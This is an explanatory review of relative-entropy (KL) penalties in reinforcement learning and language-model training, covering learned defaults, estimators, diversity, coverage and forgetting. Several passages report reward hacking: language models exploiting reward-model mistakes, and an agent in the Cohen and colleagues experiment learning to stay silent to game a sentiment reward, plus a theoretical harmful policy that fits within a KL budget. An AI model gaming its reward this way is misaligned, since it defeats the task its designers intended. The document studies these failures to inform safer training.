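Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, let the agent make that choice. Their method follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. Here the data are the actions of good policies for past tasks. The method trains the default to minimise its average divergence from those policies plus a penalty on the complexity of its weights, so the default drops inputs that don't improve its predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the default's average excess loss after K tasks, compared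 with the best single default in hindsight, shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

In a grid of four connected rooms, the agent first looked for goals in two rooms and then in the other two. The default distribution learned to ignore the goal's location and mostly predicted movement towards the nearest door. The agent adapted to the new rooms about as fast as one whose default was designed without access to the goal, and faster than one with an unrestricted default. In another test, the signal that had marked the rewarded location began to mark the unrewarded one, and the simplified default again helped.

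On tasks where a simulated walker had to stand, walk and run, the method worked better than choosing by hand which inputs to hide from the default. Its default had learned to ignore several measures of velocity as well as the task. Hiding the same inputs by hand closed only part of the performance gap, so the simplicity penalty must have helped in other ways. An unrestricted default could be harmful. Agents with such a default learned to balance a pole that started upright, but then never learned to swing up a pole that started hanging down.

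Moskovitz and colleagues write the agent's penalty in the reverse order, D(π0‖π). Galashov and colleagues had tried both orders in one task and found no significant difference. But the reversed penalty doesn't forbid actions that the default never takes, so the two orders aren't interchangeable for a designer who wants those actions ruled out.

### Two policies as each other's default

All these defaults summarise an agent's own behaviour. In June 2026, *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* introduced a system with two policies, each serving as the other's default. One seeks rewards and the other avoids punishments such as collisions. A stronger divergence penalty makes the reward-seeking policy more cautious and draws the punishment-avoiding policy towards the goal.

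Early in training, both policies rest on poor estimates, so either can become certain of a bad action and discourage the other from trying anything else. The remedy is to mix each default with a uniform distribution:

softened default = ε × uniform + (1 − ε) × companion policy

If the default distribution gives each of N actions a probability of at least ε/N, the divergence can't exceed log(N/ε). In a grid world, values of ε between 0.3 and 0.6 gave the best balance between short routes and few collisions. Keeping separate stores of good and bad experiences also helped, especially under a strong penalty.

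The system then steered a simulated robot through three mazes. Its collision rate was steadier than that of an earlier method whose two policies learned separately, and its routes were about as efficient, though it learned slightly more slowly at first. The evidence is fairly weak, because each method had only five runs and the new system's settings were tuned for these experiments, while the older methods kept their best settings from earlier work. The best value of ε was 0.6, so the uniform distribution made up more than half of each default.

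*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use websites, also assumes that the default gives every available action at least some fixed probability. The default can come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that learning converges for a given default if the number of actions is finite. Companion policies are harder to analyse because each default changes whenever the other policy does.

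### Overconfidence away from the demonstrations

A default learned from demonstrations can give an agent a good start, but it assigns little probability to actions the demonstrators rarely took. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which the demonstrators take one of two actions 98% of the time, although the other is worth 0.6 more. The agent takes the better action 6.3% of the time under a relative-entropy penalty, compared with 90.5% under a penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric.

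The figures imply a penalty weight of about 0.5. Since the Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, the penalty is at most 0.35, less than the 0.6 at stake. But the same limit would apply if the rare action were harmful and its high reward were a mistake.

A different problem arises in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied defaults that predict a normal distribution over actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. A neural network is trained to predict the mean and variance that make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Nothing in this training requires the variance to be large in unfamiliar states, and the researchers found that it collapsed towards zero there, so the default concentrated its probability on a very narrow range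 of actions where it had the least data.

As with noise in continuous control, a smaller variance increases the penalty for the same departure from the default. If the policy and the default have the same variance and their means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 125 nats when it is 0.001. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each learning step, also grows tenfold. If the default is a bad guess, the penalty for a small departure from it can therefore outweigh the reward.

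To isolate the effect of the variance, Rudner and colleagues fixed the default's average actions, which alone earned 60% of the best possible return, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the divergence and gradients grew extremely large, and the agent's returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

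They fixed this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action by comparing the current state with those in the demonstrations. Its variance grows as the state becomes less familiar. At a variance of 1, the penalty for the same gap of 0.5 is only 0.125 nats. The agent therefore follows the expert near the demonstrations and explores elsewhere.

With 25 demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door, the agent reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions. The best previous method, AWAC, needed about four times as many interactions. Another test compared defaults with identical average actions but different variances. Taking the variance from a Gaussian process led to nearly 100% success, while estimating it with neural networks, including groups of networks, led to at most 20%. Better predictions of what the expert would do can't explain the difference, because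 the average actions were the same.

Setting a minimum variance doesn't solve the problem. The neural-network defaults already had a minimum of about 0.01, but an agent in an unfamiliar state still incurred a large penalty for departing from a poor prediction. The Gaussian process also slows training. With 15,000 data points from a simulated running task, each round took 47 seconds instead of 12. In that task, however, one demonstration of 1,000 points worked as well as all 15 demonstrations, and a round then took only 16 seconds.

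### An imitator that is too open-minded

The opposite error is for the default to give nonzero probability to too many actions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a default that imitates a trusted person. Training the imitator makes D(person‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps D(agent‖imitator) small. The designer wants D(agent‖person) to be small, but small values of the other two don't guarantee this.

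Suppose a person never takes some harmful action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The relative entropy of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues argue that even a large amount of training data does little to solve this problem in new situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner, Solomonoff induction. It considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit in its program.

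We can add an exception to any explanation that fits the data: "after event E first happens, do whatever earns a very high reward." If the exception takes Δ extra bits to describe, the new explanation's prior probability is 2^−Δ times that of the old one. Until E happens, both predict the same behaviour, so data can't change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the high-reward behaviour a probability of at least 2^−Δ. An agent can then follow that behaviour indefinitely with a total divergence of at most Δ bits. For Δ = 20, this is at most 13.9 nats.

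More training data helps only by using up simple events that could serve as E, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe divergence budget would therefore have to stay small even with enormous datasets.

The argument implies danger only if a very high reward is a sign of bad behaviour, the agent is clever enough to find that behaviour, and a short program can describe it. The imitator must also resemble Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. The theorem shows that a harmful policy can fit within the KL budget, but not that training would find it.

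Switching to total variation distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions with the highest possible value would then gain probability, even if the default were the trusted person's own policy. Relative entropy at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the default.

They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a program rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's default distribution. The agent's KL divergence from this default could be at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

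With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the program rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. Much of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted more silence and continuing added little. GPT-3.5 preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, so a low divergence per token didn't prevent it.

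Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from real human behaviour, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. But their estimate is a guess about the training data, which may contain more broken transcripts than they expect. The experiment shows an agent steering its default into a simple pattern with a small initial divergence, but silence happened to suit this reward, so the result doesn't establish that high-reward behaviour is generally simple.

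### A default that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the teacher's behaviour. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose that under one explanation the teacher replies 90% of the time and stays silent 10%, while under another, equally likely one the teacher always replies. An ordinary Bayesian imitator stays silent 5% of the time, whereas the pessimistic one never stays silent, replying 90% of the time and asking for help the other 10%.

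If the true explanation is on the pessimistic imitator's list of plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues show that the true explanation stays on the list with high probability if the list is long enough. The cube of the imitator's probability of asking for help has a finite sum over time, so requests should become rare.

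Nobody has tested this default, because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. An approximation might compare several imitators. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) did this in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, penalising an agent for going where its imitators disagreed. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this approach where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the imitators might all miss the same possibility. Rudner and colleagues' results with groups of networks support that caution.

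Even a perfect default distribution would limit what an agent can achieve. In replies to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if designers can extend a reward to new situations, they can probably extend "normal behaviour" too. The counterargument was that rewards extend further, since most people would approve of a cure for malaria even if it involved some steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and aim only for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe.

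In a further reply, a commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The commenter suggested penalising divergence at several scales, such as individual tokens and summaries of the whole conversation. A teacher who never speaks might look unremarkable token by token but very strange in a summary. The commenter added that someone would have to test whether strange summaries have low probability under the default.

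## Relative-entropy penalties in language-model training

When engineers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the default is usually the model as it was before this training, and each option is a complete reply to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. That is too many to sum over, so engineers estimate the relative entropy from replies that the model generates. Some ways of estimating it push training in the wrong direction.

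Engineers first used the penalty with reward models, which imitate human judgement and make mistakes. Many now train models on mathematics and coding problems, where a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Some have since dropped the penalty.

### Guarding against a flawed reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model exploits a reward model's mistakes. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they trained language models against a small reward model, the score from the large one rose at first and later fell, following the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the relative entropy and a and b are constants. A relative-entropy penalty didn't improve the large reward model's score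 at a given divergence, so it helped about as much as stopping training early.

In the 2026 experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, quality also collapsed despite a relative-entropy penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found a milder mismatch when they trained a chat model in four ways. The version that scored highest on the reward model used in training scored lowest of the four on a second reward model, though it still beat the untrained model.

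A reward from a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than one from a learned reward model, though the program can also make mistakes. With program-checked rewards, the case for the KL penalty depends more on whether it keeps training stable, preserves variety in the model's outputs and protects the model's other skills.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

By the chain rule, the penalty for a text is a sum over its tokens. The simplest estimate, K1, adds up log(π/π0) for the tokens the model wrote. Its average is correct, but the estimate from a single text can be far too high or even negative. Another estimate, K3, adds up r − 1 − log r, where r = π0/π. Because r averages one under the policy, r − 1 averages zero, so K3 has the same average as K1. K3 is also never negative and usually varies less.

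For the commuter who splits her mornings evenly, K1 is 0.916 on tunnel mornings and −0.470 on bridge mornings, while K3 is 0.316 and 0.130. Both average 0.223 nats.

Training also needs the gradient of the penalty, which is used to adjust the model's weights. Changing the weights affects the average penalty by changing both the estimate for any given text and which texts the model writes. Engineers usually account for only one of these effects. If they subtract the estimate from the reward, the gradient omits the change in the estimate, because training treats it as a fixed number for each text. If they add the estimate to the loss, which training minimises, the gradient omits the change in which texts the model writes.

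Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the four combinations. The commuter shows how much they differ. Starting from an even split, her divergence rises at a rate of 1.386 nats per unit of tunnel probability, and a correct method should recover that slope:

| Estimate | Where engineers put it | Slope for the commuter | Result in language-model training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
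| K1 | Reward | 1.386 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | 0.186 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | 1.2 | Stable |

The k1 term in the loss has an average gradient of zero because probabilities always sum to one, so it adds noise to training without restraining the model. The k3 term gives, on average, the gradient of the reversed divergence, D(π0‖π), which still pulls the policy towards the default.

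K3 in the reward gives the difference between the two slopes, 1.386 − 1.2, so it penalises divergence in the usual order but rewards it in the reversed order. The reversed divergence grows without limit as a policy stops doing something the default does, so the model can be rewarded for no longer producing ordinary tokens. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and variance in general, but this reward for divergence is a more specific explanation.

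The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with λ between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, produced better results than K3 in the loss, which the GRPO algorithm uses. For Qwen at λ = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but these results don't show that it consistently helps more on unfamiliar subjects.

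In large training runs, a slightly outdated copy of the model often generates the texts, which biases all four gradients. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised training in cases where it broke down without a penalty.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

Published training methods differ on whether to keep the penalty. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, note that some methods for training on tasks with checkable answers omit it so that the model can move further from its starting point, while other work finds that a well-designed penalty improves reasoning and stability. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, describe how the penalty restricts which answers the model explores, but without it nothing explicitly controls how far the model drifts.

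| Method | Treatment of the penalty |
| --- | --- |
| PPO with human feedback | Subtracts it from the reward |
| GRPO, in its original form | Adds it to the loss |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | Drops it |
| ERPO (August 2026) | Applies it to the training questions instead of the answers |
| KLPO (September 2026) | Keeps it, but uses the copy of the model that wrote the training texts as the default |

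A language model gives a probability to any text, including the questions it receives. Zhou and colleagues found that the questions' probabilities kept drifting during GRPO training even while the divergence of the answers stayed low. Their method, ERPO, penalises that drift and affects the answers only indirectly, through the shared weights. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 33.6%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO. The penalty may not explain the whole gain, because the averages include sampling settings that make the text very random, where stability matters most, and ERPO also gives some questions more weight than others.

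Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, designed KLPO for agents that use tools, whose tasks can take minutes and finish at unpredictable times. Many training texts therefore come from old copies of the model. KLPO takes the Boltzmann policy with the old copy as its default and writes the formula as

λ log [π(a)/π0(a)] = r(a) − λ log Z

It then adjusts the model until the two sides match as closely as possible. This removes the need to store a separate copy of the starting model. However, as with other moving defaults, the penalty limits each step but not the total distance from the starting model.

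These papers are better evidence about research practice than about the strongest commercial models, because companies seldom publish their full recipes.

### The cost in right answers

Suppose the default policy answers a question correctly with probability q, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Boltzmann policy then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/λ). If q = 10%, the default odds are 1 to 9. Setting λ = 0.25 multiplies them by 54.6, to about 6 to 1, so the model is right 86% of the time.

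*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula and a corresponding one for the reversed penalty, λ D(π0‖π). For a default that is right 10% of the time, the best policies are right this often:

| λ | Usual penalty | Reversed penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |
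| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99.1% |

With the usual penalty, the shortfall shrinks exponentially as λ falls, but with the reversed penalty it is roughly λ times the default's error rate when λ is small. GRPO's shortfall may be closer to the last column, because the K3 term in its loss pushes the model at each token as the reversed penalty would.

Harder questions need a weaker penalty. If the default policy answers a question correctly one time in a million, the best policy under the usual KL penalty answers it correctly only 2% of the time at λ = 0.1, but 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.05.

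Many experiments use penalty weights of 0.05 or less. With the usual penalty at these weights, the best policy gets a question wrong less than once in ten million attempts, even if the default model answers it correctly only 10% of the time. If such a weak penalty visibly reduces a model's accuracy, the likely cause is its effect on the course of training.

### Penalising only changes among right answers

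The reversed divergence is the sum of three parts: the change in how often the model is right, the change in how it divides its probability among right answers, and the same for wrong answers. The August 2026 proposal, Correctness-Conditioned KL Regularization (CoKL), keeps only the part about right answers. It therefore doesn't penalise a model for no longer giving wrong answers, but does penalise it for changing how often it gives each right answer relative to the others.

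With CoKL, the best policy always answers correctly and keeps the default's relative probabilities among correct answers, whatever the penalty weight λ. With the ordinary penalty, the best policy approaches this one as λ goes to zero. In theory, CoKL's penalty can therefore be strong enough to protect variety without making the model less accurate.

To apply CoKL, engineers first collect correct answers from the starting model and discard questions it never answered correctly. During training, CoKL raises the probability of these stored answers and lowers the probability of correct answers that the current model writes. These effects cancel on average when the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

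The researchers tested CoKL on three sizes of Qwen3, which they trained on mathematics and then on chat. For mathematics, a score of 100 means that chat training did no harm, and 0 means that it did as much harm as training without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after training without a penalty. Each cell gives the results for the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

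| Penalty during chat training | Mathematics retained | Chat ability gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual order, all answers | 68, 26, −340 | 85, 102, 78 |
| Reversed order, all answers | 71, 73, 45 | 93, 98, 102 |
| CoKL | 72, 75, 46 | 101, 101, 104 |

Applying the reversed penalty to all answers preserved almost as much mathematical ability as CoKL. CoKL's advantage was mainly in chat, where it scored between two and eight points higher. The largest model lost over four times as much mathematical ability under the usual penalty as with no penalty, so adding a penalty doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of estimator could matter here, as well as the order of the distributions in the divergence.

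The experiment doesn't directly test the theorem, which assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same questions. In a simpler simulation that met this condition, models trained with CoKL kept more of the different right answers than models trained with other penalties, at about the same accuracy (96%).

### Why diversity can vanish

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike. A common explanation is that the usual KL divergence is "mode-seeking", meaning it favours one peak of a distribution over covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this idea comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single bell curve, to complicated distributions. A flexible model can match several peaks at once with either order of the divergence. They argue that the distribution training aims for often has little variety itself, so even perfect training would produce similar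 answers.

With a weak penalty, small differences in reward lead to enormous differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the default and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at λ = 0.001 the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A reward model rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score, so in practice the best policy concentrates on whichever answer scores highest.

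With right-or-wrong rewards, right answers keep their default ratio, so reducing λ doesn't make the rarer ones any more common relative to the others.

When two answers have different rewards, one value of λ makes them equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the default produces one answer about 6.7 times as often as another, but the rarer answer has a reward of 1 and the common one has a reward of 0.75. The two are equally likely at λ = 0.25/log 6.7, or about 0.13. The higher-reward answer is more likely only when λ is below that value.

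In a test of the argument, Qwen2.5-3B was asked to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either answer. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most of the runs gave only 1, which the starting model favoured.

In theory, the best policy would keep the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. This run produced only 2s, so the training process must have removed some of the variety. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. In its mathematical model, training without a penalty ends with only the correct strategy that was most likely at the start. The language model samples that strategy more often, so training reinforces it more, and the gap keeps growing. The answer that was less likely at the start could also take over in this way if, by chance, it came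 up more often early in training.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. It takes the most common good answer, z, as an anchor and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + λ log [π0(z)/π0(y)]

The bonus exactly offsets the default's higher probability of z, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. If the default produces z four times as often as y, y gets a bonus of λ log 4.

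In the number task, many runs with MARA produced 1s and 2s about equally often and still learned the required format. In the chat experiment, MARA raised the score from the second reward model and improved most measures of variety, but not the one based on meaning. In a drug-discovery task, runs with MARA produced 4% to 12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the broader variety of their structures was about the same.

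MARA's target makes all good texts equally likely, so a solution that can be phrased in a thousand ways would get a thousand times the probability of one with a single phrasing. Rambling correct answers also far outnumber concise ones, so an engineer probably wouldn't want a model to reach the target exactly.

### Coverage and sharpening

Engineers measure a model's coverage, the range of questions it can solve given many attempts, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. Training "sharpens" a model when it makes success on a single attempt more likely but reduces coverage.

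Suppose a model solves one question on 50% of attempts and another on 1%. After training, it solves the easier question on 99% of attempts and the harder one on 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 50%, but average pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 55%.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Usually, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a task that the starting models rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, Qwen's coverage changed in opposite directions depending on whether it trained on mathematics alone or also on 5,000 coding problems.

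They also compared the methods Qwen used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before training and 16 after. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after training used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These methods weren't necessarily new to the model, because a method with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has a 44% chance of being absent from all 16.

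The usual penalty doesn't by itself explain a loss of coverage. With right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy has a higher success rate than the default on every training question that the default gets right only some of the time. Coverage can therefore fall only if training doesn't reach that policy or if training affects other questions. Cheng and colleagues study the second possibility with a mathematical model in which a language model chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours strategies that worked on the training questions, and this preference spreads to questions with similar internal representations. Coverage rises if those questions need a rare strategy that training favoured, and falls if they need one that training suppressed.

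Matrenok and colleagues instead change what the model earns from each success. If p is the chance that one attempt is right, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a small increase in p is worth k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much as in ordinary training. They prove that the best policy for pass@k is still a Boltzmann policy, but with a different penalty weight for each question:

effective λ = λ / [k (1 − p\*)ᵏ⁻¹]

where p\* is the success rate of the best policy. With λ = 0.25, the success rates per attempt are:

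| Default's success rate | Best policy for pass@1 | Best policy for pass@4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 86% | 49% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 82% |

Training for pass@4 makes the model much better at the hardest question and hardly changes its performance on the easiest. On the hardest question, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 73%, compared with 19% for the policy trained on single attempts. However, training for pass@4 lowers the success rate per attempt on the other two questions, which matters if users see only one answer.

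KAPPO estimates the starting model's success rate on each question once, then adjusts either the penalty weight or the reward. In mathematics and coding tests, it matched a method that optimises pass@k directly by scoring groups of answers, while sampling far fewer answers.

Protecting coverage this way doesn't protect variety within a question, because the right answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other as under the default. A model could solve more questions and still solve each one the same way every time. Protecting coverage this way also can't help when the default gives every right answer zero probability.

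### Staying close without a penalty

Training a model on a new task can damage skills it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers from another source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. Even without a relative-entropy penalty, reinforcement learning damaged other skills much less than supervised fine-tuning that reached similar performance on the new task.

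One explanation for why reinforcement learning can move a model less far from its starting distribution than imitation does is that it is on-policy. The model learns from answers it writes itself, so it can reinforce only answers it already gives some of the time. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and learns to be right every time, with its right answers in the same proportions as before. Its divergence from the starting model is log 10, or 2.3 nats. If it instead learns to always give a teacher's correct solution that it would have written one time in a million, its divergence is 13.8 nats, though it is right just as often.

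Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an idealised form of reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the always-correct policy that diverges least from the starting model. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, training without a penalty eventually concentrates the policy on the most common correct strategy, moving it further from the starting model than necessary.

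One experiment on what predicts forgetting used a task small enough to train many networks to completion. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, and was then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the task had many correct solutions. The reversed divergence, D(π0‖π), measured on the new task, predicted how much the networks forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The usual divergence did almost as well, at 0.93, while measures of how much the networks' weights had changed reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for the reversed divergence was 0.71.

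On the small task, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which always-correct set of answers diverged least from the starting network and used it for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they chose the divergence of the training answers instead of just observing it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. But the correlation between the reversed divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. This relationship is clearly weaker than the one with an R² of 0.71, although the two figures aren't exactly comparable because the 0.71 comes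 from fitting a curve.

Some individual results are hard to reconcile with a general law. A small Qwen model that learned general-knowledge questions from its own initial answers had a divergence of 3.0 and lost an average of 14 points on other tasks, while a small Llama model that learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing. Divergence on a new task may therefore be useful for comparing ways of training on that task, but the same divergence can accompany very different losses when the training tasks differ.

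Chen and colleagues also removed the explicit penalty by reducing λ from 0.05 to zero. Forgetting stayed about the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. In the CoKL experiments, by contrast, several penalties preserved much of the mathematical ability that models lost without one. CoKL applies its penalty to a separate set of questions. The usual penalty applies to the task the model is learning, so it can't directly measure damage to skills that task doesn't use.

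On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting. Cheng and colleagues found that their models got worse at some tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and that Qwen and Gemma often changed in opposite directions after training on the same problems. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, on-policy learning preserved an old skill when the new one was close to something the model already did, but began to damage the old skill as that distance grew.

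Training on answers from a recent version of the model, even if it isn't the latest, can also limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues used supervised training but had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, and kept only the correct ones. The model forgot little or nothing, and it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training on the new task. Using the starting model's own answers throughout caused severe forgetting.
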